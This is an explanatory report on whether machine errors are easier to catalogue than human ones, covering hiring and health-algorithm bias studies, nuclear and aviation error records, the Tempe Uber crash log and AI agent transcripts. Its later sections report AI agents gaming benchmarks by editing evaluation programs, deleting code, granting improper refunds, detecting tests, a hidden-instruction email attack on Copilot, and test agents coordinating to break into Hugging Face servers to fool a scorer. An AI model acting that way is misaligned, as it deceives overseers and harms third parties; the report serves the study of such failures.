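# Are machine errors easier to catalogue than human errors? Logging, replay, shadow testing and deliberate search

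## What is an error catalogue, and why might machines be easier to catalogue than people?

An error catalogue is an organised record of the kinds of error a person or system makes, with their causes, the conditions in which they occur and their frequency. An error here is any outcome that falls short of what the person or system was supposed to do, by a standard that somebody can state. A list of accidents is not yet a catalogue, because it records events without sorting them by kind of error. A hospital can do little if it knows only the date of a patient's death, but if it knows that its nurses confuse two drugs with similar labels, it can change the labels.

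Airlines, hospitals and psychologists have kept such records of human error for decades. Engineers now want them for machines that act with little supervision: self-driving cars, language models (programs such as ChatGPT or Claude, which produce text piece by piece) and agents (language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database). These machines make mistakes that people find odd, but engineers can record the mistakes, run them again and search for more. Some researchers conclude that machine errors will eventually be better catalogued than human ones.

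### One human error and one machine error

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has co-authored one study of human error and one of machine error, which together provide two sample entries for an error catalogue.

The human entry concerns hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether American employers treat equally qualified applicants differently by race. Comparing real applicants could not settle this, because employers know things about them that researchers don't, so the two economists invented applicants. They altered real résumés from job sites, sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool, and answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. Most employers got four résumés, two from each pool. In each pair, the economists randomly assigned one résumé a distinctively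 White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. They collected the replies through phone lines with voicemail.

Of the 2,435 résumés with White-sounding names, 9.65% drew an interview callback, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American-sounding names. Only the names can explain the gap, which was about as large as the gain from eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American-sounding names, an increase that could be due to chance.

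The experiment measured the error well, but it did not show which employers discriminated or why. Each advertisement received only four résumés, so one employer's replies are weak evidence of discrimination. Employers favoured the applicants with White-sounding names in 8.4% of the advertisements and the other applicants in 3.5%, and chance alone would produce some of each. The gap was about the same across occupations and industries, and employers who advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" did no better. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that existing economic models of discrimination explain the full pattern poorly. They measured only callbacks, so the study does not show who would have got the job or at what wage.

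The machine entry comes from health care. American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial software to pick the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), obtained one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with its inputs, the quantity its makers had set it to predict, and the patients' later health records. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. In the team's simulation, closing this gap raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically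 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In this case the researchers could explain the error. The program predicted next year's medical costs as a stand-in for illness. At the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients, partly because they face more obstacles to getting care, so an accurate forecast of cost understates how ill they are. To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors in the same way on the same data, changing only the quantity to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was chronic illness. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When the researchers and the manufacturer switched the target to a mix of health and cost in a trial on stored data, the excess illness among Black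 patients fell by 84%. The improved product was still only planned at publication.

| | Hiring managers | Health-care program |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Applicants with African-American-sounding names get fewer callbacks than equally qualified applicants | Black patients get lower risk scores than equally ill White patients |
| Where it appeared | Sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago, 2001–02 | One academic hospital, 2013–15, and the manufacturer's national data |
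| Size | 6.45% called back, against 9.65% | 4.8 chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile, against 3.8 |
| Cause | Not established | Cost served as the stand-in for illness |
| Remedy | None tried in the study | A new target cut the gap by 84% on stored data |

The health study complicates the table because it shows that a good record is not enough to find an error; someone also has to check it against the right standard. At the program's median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995, so checking the scores against cost would have shown almost nothing wrong. The error appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with diagnoses, blood pressure and blood sugar.

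The same case helps explain why machine errors seem unfamiliar. People usually anticipate each other's mistakes by putting themselves in the other person's place, and everyone has some experience of fatigue, haste and prejudice. It is hard to imagine a doctor who, asked for the sickest patients, lists the most expensive ones. Mullainathan (2019), in the talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, called algorithms "inherently literal objects", which optimise only the objective their makers gave them. Image-recognition programs fail in even stranger ways. Researchers can make a program mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. They call these altered pictures adversarial examples.

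### Logging, replay, shadow mode and deliberate search

An error that is hard to foresee may still be easy to write down. Engineers rely on four techniques for this.

A log is a system's timestamped record of its inputs, internal outputs and actions. A self-driving car's log might hold the camera image of a cyclist, the label the software gave the cyclist and the time the brakes came on. Engineers call an agent's log a transcript. It contains the messages, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results.

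Replay means running a recorded case again, as when engineers feed last week's images of the cyclist to a new version of the software and check the label. An exact replay reproduces every step. Resampling restarts the system from a recorded point and has it generate a new continuation, usually many times, which suits language models because they normally pick their words partly at random. Open-loop replay feeds the system recorded inputs, which its new outputs cannot change. Closed-loop replay re-creates the scene in simulation, so if the car brakes earlier, the rest of the scene changes too. A counterfactual replay changes one thing, such as the colour of the cyclist's jacket, to see whether the outcome changes.

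Mullainathan's talk contains a good example of the open-loop kind and its main weakness. He and his co-authors trained an algorithm to predict which arrested people would commit crimes if released before trial, then simulated its choices on past cases from New York, where judges had released 74% of defendants. They calculated that the algorithm's choices would have led to about a quarter less crime at the same release rate. But the court records don't contain what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the team had to use statistical methods to deal with that gap.

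In shadow mode, a system runs on live inputs, and engineers record its outputs without acting on them. For example, a person drives a car while the software computes when it would have braked, and engineers examine the moments when the software's choice differed from the driver's.

Deliberate search means generating test cases to make a system fail. A simulator can vary a pedestrian's speed and timing thousands of times until the simulated car hits one. Engineers can then keep these failures as regression tests, which they run on each new version to check that the errors have not returned. Deliberate search can also be used on people, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with fictitious résumés. The employers in that study did not know they were being tested, whereas some language models can recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

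### The optimistic argument

In the newspaper column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compared his two studies of bias, one of hiring managers and one of a health program. Finding the managers' bias "resembled a complex covert operation", with months of faxing and waiting by the phone before the first data point came in. Finding the program's bias was a statistical exercise, which he likened to querying the program about one patient after another, hundreds of thousands of times. The team did not need to query the program, because it could work from about 100,000 logged scores, one for each patient and year.

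He then turns to explanation. People's accounts of their own behaviour are, in his words, "shifting and constructed after the fact", whereas a researcher can change one input to an algorithm and hold everything else constant. Finally, on repair, he wrote that training people against implicit bias has a modest effect at best, while his team already had a prototype that would fix the health program.

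Some of the difference between the two studies comes from access. The hiring study had to work from outside the firms, while the health study had the program's data from inside. Obermeyer and colleagues stressed how unusual that was, because most large algorithms are proprietary and researchers typically have to test them from outside too, often without learning why a disparity arises. But access probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if a firm opened every hiring file to researchers, it would have no document stating what its managers were really weighing, as the health program did for its algorithm.

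That last point is close to the thesis of *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2020). The paper argues that algorithms require far more specificity than human decisions usually allow, which gives investigators more ways to probe a decision. The makers of the health program had to choose a quantity to predict, and an outsider with the right papers could then identify that choice and dispute it. The paper does not claim that algorithms are fairer, and it warns that, as people apply them today, they can increase the risk of discrimination. It makes the benefit conditional on "the right changes to legal and regulatory systems".

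According to Mullainathan's column, such changes would require firms to store an algorithm's inputs, including the data used to build and test it, much as financial firms already preserve their records. A well-funded agency with trained auditors would have to examine what the firms stored. He added that no such regulation existed at the time.

The health program was a fairly simple scoring tool, but Kim and Eisler say in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) that the argument carries over to language models. They list three ways in which algorithms are easier than people to challenge for discrimination. Algorithms apply the same criteria to every input (consistency), a tester can reproduce their outputs (replicability), and they follow one uniform process instead of a mix of motives, habits and office culture (which they call flatness). Their legal example is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, in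 which the US Supreme Court held that the discretion of thousands of managers did not amount to one practice that the plaintiffs could challenge together. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, a federal court treated an AI screening system as a "unified policy".

Language models pose an obvious problem for consistency, because they can give different answers to the same question. Kim and Eisler reply that the answers come from a fixed distribution, so the pattern across many cases stays stable. They cite an experiment in which language models scored about 361,000 résumés and showed consistent racial and gender disparities. A stable pattern is enough for a catalogue that records how often a model makes a certain error, but not for an investigator who wants to know why an agent deleted a particular database.

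Flatness seems the weakest of the three properties. A network with billions of parameters may repeat one uniform operation and still contain many interacting mechanisms, which anyone explaining an error has to separate. Kim and Eisler can set this problem aside because the opening stage of a discrimination claim needs only inputs and outputs, but anyone compiling an error catalogue that records causes has to deal with it.

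A neural network is a large set of simple computing units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths, or weights, come from training. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of these networks, lists the ways in which his work is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, without noise, and if he misses something he can go back to the same neurons, unchanged. He has all the weights, while neuroscientists are still struggling to map the brain's connections. He can also switch a neuron off or edit it. In one experiment he cites, researchers removed certain features from a game-playing agent, which blinded it to one type of enemy but left its other skills intact.

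Researchers in different places can also study the identical network, whereas no two brains share a neuron. Anyone who has the weights file can copy the network, run the copy, reset it and run it again as often as the investigation requires, which is impossible with a driver after a crash.

Olah's best examples come from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. He counts only about 1,000 distinct neurons for early vision in it, compared with some 150 million in the corresponding region of the human brain. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Researchers can still measure all of them, but it is much less clear that they can use the measurements to explain a particular mistake.

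### The main objection

Critics of the optimistic view can accept most of this and still object that a machine can go wrong in a huge number of ways and that it changes quickly. A request of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10<sup>470</sup> forms. Nearly all are gibberish, but the ones that make sense still far outnumber the tests that anyone could run. Mullainathan and his colleagues found racial gaps because they looked for them, but nobody tests for an error that nobody has imagined. People also face endlessly varied situations, but they have similar brains and much experience in common, so one tired driver's mistakes are a fair guide to another's. A developer may replace a model within months. The new version can lose old errors and acquire new ones, and the catalogue then describes a machine that is no longer in use. The optimists are right only if machine errors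 fall into a manageable number of kinds and enough of those kinds persist from one version to the next. The dispute is therefore about coverage, the share of future errors that belong to kinds already in the catalogue, which neither the hiring study nor the health study measured.

### Six requirements of a useful catalogue

None of these works sets out what a catalogue must do to be useful. This report therefore uses its own working list of six requirements, given below, and applies the same list to people and machines.

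1. Errors leave a record. A manager who puts a résumé aside usually leaves no trace of the reason, and a machine without a log leaves none either.
2. Investigators can reproduce the errors. Sometimes this means the same event step by step, and sometimes the same error at the same rate over many attempts.
3. Investigators can explain them. An explanation should name something that changes the outcome when somebody alters it, as the choice of target did in the health program.
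4. The catalogue covers most of the errors still to come. Ten thousand entries are of little use if next month's errors are mostly of new kinds.
5. The entries stay valid over time, through new versions of the machine or new generations of staff, and also when the surroundings change.
6. The people who need the catalogue can consult it. They include regulators, injured people and rival developers with similar machines. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), a review of 15 American enforcement actions, names information barriers among the practical obstacles to such cases, and Kim and Eisler blame missing information for the scarcity of successful lawsuits over discrimination by algorithms.

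## How well have human errors been catalogued?

People have catalogued human error for much longer than machine error, and many catalogues of human error use a version of the classification that the British psychologist James Reason set out in *Human Error* (1990). In a slip, the plan is right but the action goes wrong, as when a nurse reaches for one drug and picks up the bottle beside it. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when the nurse forgets to give the dose. A mistake is a fault in the plan itself. If a doctor misdiagnoses pneumonia as heart failure and the nurse gives the heart drug exactly as ordered, both have done what they intended, but the patient gets the wrong treatment.

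People often notice their own slips because what happened is visibly different from what they meant to do. Mistakes are harder to catch because everything goes to plan until the result is bad, and an observer can't recognise the mistake without knowing what the person believed. The existing catalogues therefore cover slips and lapses better than mistakes.

### Error probabilities for nuclear plants

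Nuclear engineers have quantified human error in unusual detail. To estimate the chance of a serious accident, they needed to know how often operators misread a dial or leave the wrong valve shut, as well as how often pumps fail. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) tabulates estimates of how likely an operator is to skip a valve while following a written procedure, forget part of a spoken instruction, or miss a colleague's error when checking their work. It gives separate figures for novices and for people under stress.

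A typical entry gives the probability of misreading a number on a dial. In the final edition of 1983, Swain and Guttmann put it at 0.003, or three errors per thousand readings, with an "error factor" of 3. Dividing and multiplying by that factor gives an uncertainty range of 0.001 to 0.009. Their figure for a digital display is 0.001, so an engineer can estimate how much replacing dials with digital displays would reduce reading errors.

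Records of errors in real control rooms were scarce, so the two engineers had to get many of their error probabilities from other sources. Their 1980 draft lists simulators, other process industries, military data, field studies, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) had already described the probabilities as "derived" and "generic". The handbook's abstract claims only that they should be good enough to compare designs within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants". In the early 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a series of reports on how to get error probabilities from experts, and a much later NRC data report still combines expert judgement with operating records, simulator runs and experiments.

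In 2014 the NRC published *The International HRA Empirical Study*, a large test of methods for estimating the probability of human error (HRA stands for human reliability analysis). Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with emergencies in a research simulator at Halden, Norway, without knowing the scenarios in advance. Thirteen teams of analysts, several using methods derived from the handbook, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task. The staff who scored the crews did not see the predictions.

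Each emergency had an easy and a hard version. In one emergency, a tube ruptured in a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and close it off. All fourteen crews managed this in the easy version. In the hard version, some of the radiation readings that help identify the leak also failed, and seven crews did not manage it.

The predictions varied widely between methods, although every team had the same detailed description of the task. Some analysts gave low probabilities of failure to the tasks on which the crews did worst, and many ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. No method was consistently more cautious than the others, so a regulator can't pick one as the safe choice. The analysts also misjudged how errors combine. They assumed that a crew that had failed to start an emergency cooling procedure in time would probably keep failing, but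 every such crew started it before the reactor core would have been damaged.

The NRC traced the excessive optimism partly to analyses that left out diagnosis, the step at which a crew works out what is wrong and where mistakes, in Reason's sense, arise. The 1980 draft of the handbook has the same imbalance, with whole chapters on displays, switches and valves but about a page on errors of judgement, in its chapter on data sources. The Halden results are good evidence about hard tasks, but fourteen crews are too few to measure rare errors, so the results can't be used to check an entry as small as 0.003.

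### Reports from pilots

Aviation relies more on asking people. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had the same misunderstanding and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but it had no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

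The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American pilots and can suspend them, opened a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said that someone other than the regulator had to receive the reports, and NASA took over the job in 1976.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects incident reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. The FAA waives any fine or suspension if the person reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently, was not involved in a crime or an accident, and has no violation on record for the previous five years. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If a report goes on to full analysis, the analysts may telephone the reporter with questions, and they code the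 incident under a standard set of categories. They remove everything that could identify the reporter and destroy the original report.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for pavement in use. A system like this could have passed United's 1974 warning on to TWA.

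The reports are a poor guide to how often errors happen, because nobody has to file one. The number NASA received fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded flights and not because pilots had improved. People also report only what they noticed, which again favours slips over mistakes. NASA keeps a broad category for every report, but only some reports get the full analysis and enter the public database. InvestigateWest, a news organisation, put the share at 20% some years ago. NASA destroys the original reports, so a later researcher with a new question can't go back to the pilot.

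### Crashes missing from police records

Records of road crashes are less complete. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimated that the United States had about 14.2 million crashes in 2019 and that 53.2% had no police report. The missing share was 59.7% for crashes that only damaged property, 31.9% for crashes that injured someone, and zero for fatal crashes. Drivers often don't call the police after a minor crash, and officers who are called may not file a report if the damage is below a threshold, which ranges from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii.

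These percentages are uncertain. They derive from telephone interviews in 2009 and 2010 with about 2,300 households that had recently had a crash. The *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*, published by the federal road safety agency NHTSA, found that roughly 30% of crashes went unreported. A similar survey in 1981 had found 47%. Blincoe and colleagues arrived at a higher figure than 30%, mainly because insurers' records contained far more claims than the interviews implied. The road catalogue is therefore close to complete for deaths and the worst injuries, but it is unclear how many minor crashes are missing.

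Police reports also contain little reliable information about why a driver erred. Between 2005 and 2007, NHTSA sent its own investigators to crash scenes to survey the causes. *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2015) attributed the "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events, to the driver in 94% of cases. Of these, 41% were recognition errors, such as inattention, and 33% were decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions. Singh warned against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash. The investigators also arrived after the crash, so they had to use the scene and interviews to infer what the driver had been doing.

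Cameras remove some of that guesswork. In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cameras and sensors to people's cars and record them driving as usual for months. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) followed 100 cars for about a year and captured 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes in enough detail to analyse. In almost 80% of the crashes, the driver had looked away from the road just before the trouble began. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) examined 905 crashes from a later study of more than 3,500 drivers and found driver error, impairment, fatigue or distraction in almost 90% of them.

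Drivers also look away many times a day without hitting anything, so researchers have to compare the seconds before a crash with ordinary driving before they can call distraction a risk. That comparison works well for behaviour a camera can record, but video shows much less of the error when a driver looks straight at a cyclist and misjudges her speed.

### Why investigators cannot rerun a person

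Investigators can't rerun a human error, even if they have a perfect video of it. A nurse who gave the wrong drug will remember doing so, and if investigators put her back on the ward with the same two bottles, she will read the labels more carefully. They can't erase that memory, and another nurse would have different training and habits. If they explain the purpose of the exercise to the new nurse, she will also know which error to avoid. Evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested, is a similar problem for machines.

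Accident investigators faced this problem after US Airways Flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River on 15 January 2009. The Airbus A320 had taken off from LaGuardia airport in New York, hit a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. It never climbed above about 3,060 feet. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the river, and everyone on board survived. In its accident report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined whether he could have glided to a runway instead.

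The investigators programmed flight simulators at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse with the accident's winds, temperature, aircraft weight and flight path. The replay was closed-loop, since the simulated aircraft responded to the pilot. Fully briefed pilots flew 20 attempts, starting shortly before the engines failed. The investigators discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. In the other 15, the pilots turned for an airport immediately, and eight attempts ended in a safe landing: two of six at LaGuardia's runway 22, five of seven at its runway 13, and one of two at Teterboro airport in New Jersey.

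Those eight landings are weak evidence against Sullenberger, because the pilots who made them expected the engines to fail and had already decided to turn. The NTSB noted that an immediate turn leaves out the time a crew needs to recognise the bird strike and choose a course of action. To allow for this, the investigators had a pilot wait 35 seconds before heading for runway 13, and that attempt failed.

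They tried the delay only once, and that one failure is weak evidence, since pilots who turned immediately for the same runway also failed in two of seven attempts. Data from the real flight are better evidence that the delay mattered. The aircraft sank from about 3,060 feet to about 1,650 in 40 seconds, although it converted some of that height into speed. When the simulator results came out, CBS News reported that an immediate return would have succeeded "barely", but added that the captain would have had little or no time to assess the situation. The NTSB, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, concluded that ditching in the river "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable".

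The investigators could simulate the loss of thrust as often as they liked, but not with a pilot who was experiencing it for the first time, so they added a 35-second delay to account for Sullenberger's surprise.

### What makes people easier to catalogue

For many purposes, though, investigators don't need the same person again, because other people make the same error. In the Toulouse tests, for example, investigators asked pilots to touch down on the simulated river at an angle of −0.5°, in line with the shallow descent assumed in the aircraft's certification for water landings. Sullenberger had hit the water at −3.4°. In 11 of 12 usable runs, the pilots came down at between −1.5° and −3.6°, and only an Airbus test pilot with an unusual technique did better. The steep touchdown therefore reflected a limit of ordinary piloting rather than a fault of Sullenberger's. Similarly, the Halden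 study gave the same emergency to fourteen crews, so the researchers could estimate an error rate without running any crew twice.

Findings about some people's errors can apply to others because people share a biology that changes very slowly. The limits of human attention and memory are much the same as they were in 1980, so an old finding about misread dials is probably still valid wherever dials are used. Laboratory results support this for some errors of judgement. For *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 participants in 36 groups. One experiment tested anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just heard. For example, people estimate the distance from San Francisco to New York differently if they first hear that it is more than 1,500 miles than if they hear that it is less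 than 6,000. Anchoring replicated strongly, and ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently. Two did not replicate at all, including a claim that glimpsing the American flag makes people more conservative, which suggests that a catalogue of human error needs checking like any other.

People who share the same biology can still respond differently to the same situation. The Halden crews all worked at one plant and followed emergency procedures, yet they handled the same emergency in very different ways. The NRC found that these differences contributed to success or failure, so an average error rate is little help in predicting which crew will fail.

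Investigators can also ask people what they saw and what they were trying to do. Mullainathan's complaint that such accounts are constructed after the fact applies here, and people can't report what they never noticed. But an interview can reveal something that nobody thought to record. Flight 1549's first officer said he knew at once which emergency checklist to use, and could find it quickly, because he had just finished his training. Both pilots said they were too low and had too little time to begin its second and third parts. Airbus had designed the checklist for engine failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time, and told the investigators it had not considered writing one for low altitude.

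## What do machine logs record, and what do they miss?

After a self-driving car crashes, investigators have to rely on the car's log to find out what its software detected and planned, whereas the investigators of Flight 1549 could question its pilots.

The most useful logs record the result of each step the software takes. A self-driving car's sensors produce camera images, radar echoes, and readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software picks out objects in this data and gives each one a label, a position and a speed. It predicts where each object will go, plans a path for the car, and sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. With such a log, an investigator can look for the first step that went wrong. A car that hits a cyclist because its cameras didn't detect her needs a different fix from one that detected her but predicted that she would stop.

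### The Tempe crash, second by second

Uber gave the NTSB a log of this kind after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber also played back the sensor data for the investigators, who used it to build a timeline. This is a shortened version:

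| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
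| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors gave the software enough warning. The car was still about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and by a rough calculation it could have stopped in about 140 feet, even within Uber's limits on automatic braking. The error was in how the software predicted the woman's path. It combined an object's past positions with a goal that depended on the object's label. It assumed, for instance, that a vehicle would normally continue along its lane. But whenever the label changed, the software ignored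 the past positions. The woman was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, but after each new label the software treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB traced to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only braking harder than Uber's limit allowed could have prevented the collision. Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in such an emergency, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The log records the pause but not the reason for it, so investigators had to learn from Uber that it had been worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need.

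The car's log contained far less about the operator. She told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that just before the crash she had been using the tablet through which operators communicated with the software. But the tablet's data showed no touch in the last 19 minutes of the drive. A camera facing into the cabin showed her looking down at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down there about six seconds before impact and back at the road about one second before. That spot was outside the camera's view, so the footage didn't show what she was looking at. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show.

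These sources show where the driver was looking, but not necessarily what she noticed. The NTSB also couldn't tell from the video when an attentive driver would have seen the woman. She appears in the forward-facing footage about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the footage suggests.

### What an agent's transcript contains

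Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. For an agent that handles airline bookings, the inputs are the customer's request, the airline's policy, the list of available tools and any standing instructions from the model's developer. During execution, the agent repeatedly writes some reasoning, calls a tool, such as a search of the bookings database, and receives a result or an error message that feeds into the next step. This loop may run a few times or thousands of times. The outputs are the agent's final answer and, in a test, the grade. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's instructions and decision too, because graders also make errors.

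Even the inputs can be hard to recover. The test's designers, the model's developer and the developer of the scaffold (the code that connects the model to its tools) may each supply part of the text, so an investigator has to piece together the full input. Small omissions from a log can matter. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a safety test called AgentHarm, whose error messages contained a folder name such as "benchmark". The name revealed to the models that they were being tested, and researchers noticed it only later. If the transcripts had left out the tools' replies, nobody reading them could have found the clue.

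An investigator who wants to explain a harmful incident needs more than the transcript. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask developers to keep three kinds of information:

- Activity logs for every component, including the filters and any second model that checks the main one's work.
- Documentation of the system, including the exact version of the model, a history of recent changes, and the random settings that anyone would need to rerun it.
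- Details of the tools, including what they allowed the agent to do, how it got access, and their state before, during and after the incident, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

They chose this list by working backwards from possible causes. An agent might leak a customer's data because its developer trained it badly, because a web page contained hidden instructions, or because the agent misread a request. A transcript is good evidence about the web page and the misreading, but it may contain nothing about the training. The Tempe log had a similar limit, since the one-second pause resulted from Uber's design decisions.

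Ezell and colleagues apply the list to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential information. Microsoft fixed the problem. Public notices describe the attack, but they do not show whether Copilot misidentified the hidden instructions as the user's or identified them as an outsider's and followed them anyway. An error catalogue should list these as different errors because they may need different repairs. Public databases of AI incidents rarely help with such questions because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions.

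### Errors that a pass-or-fail score hides

Developers usually measure agents with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, each graded pass or fail. Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can trust these scores without examining the logs, and they collected cases in which an error was visible in the logs but not in the score.

Some agents passed without doing the task, by finding the answers to hacking puzzles in blog posts, looking up a later version of the code they were supposed to repair, or changing the evaluation program so that it reported success. Others failed for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as a missing tool. In one benchmark, a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. A failing score can also hide how serious an error was. A coding agent scores zero whether it makes a small syntax error or destroys someone's work by deleting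 an entire branch of a project's code.

Kirgis and colleagues used τ-Bench Airline as a case study. In this benchmark, an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow the airline's policy. They used language models to read the logs, then checked by hand, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. An agent's score is the share of tasks it gets right on all of five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that the agents averaged less than 2% on the faulty tasks, so half of the benchmark measured very little about the agents' ability.

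Another team had already found many of the same faults, which makes the result more credible. However, Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost no agent passed, so they may have missed faults that let agents pass too easily.

The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. That ratio is only approximate, because it comes from just 13 tasks and a language model judged the conversations.

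Kirgis and colleagues doubt that better benchmarks could replace log analysis. They agree that a perfect benchmark would not need it, but think nobody is likely to build one, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. A log can contain an error that nobody thought to test for, but somebody still has to recognise it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was a hard test of whether transcripts are good evidence, because it involved hundreds of agents over several days. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Many of the tasks, perhaps 30% to 40%, were impossible to complete in the intended way.

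Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised in a shared software store. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

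The investigators could reconstruct most of what happened from these records. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues identified the agent that started the board on 8 July and found its first request for help. They traced how it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then gave assignments to many more. They could also see how quickly the attack grew, and that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in.

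According to their written reasoning, the agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Many wrote that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group. They also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The transcripts recorded this belief, but the investigators needed information from OpenAI to find out that its scorer made no such check.

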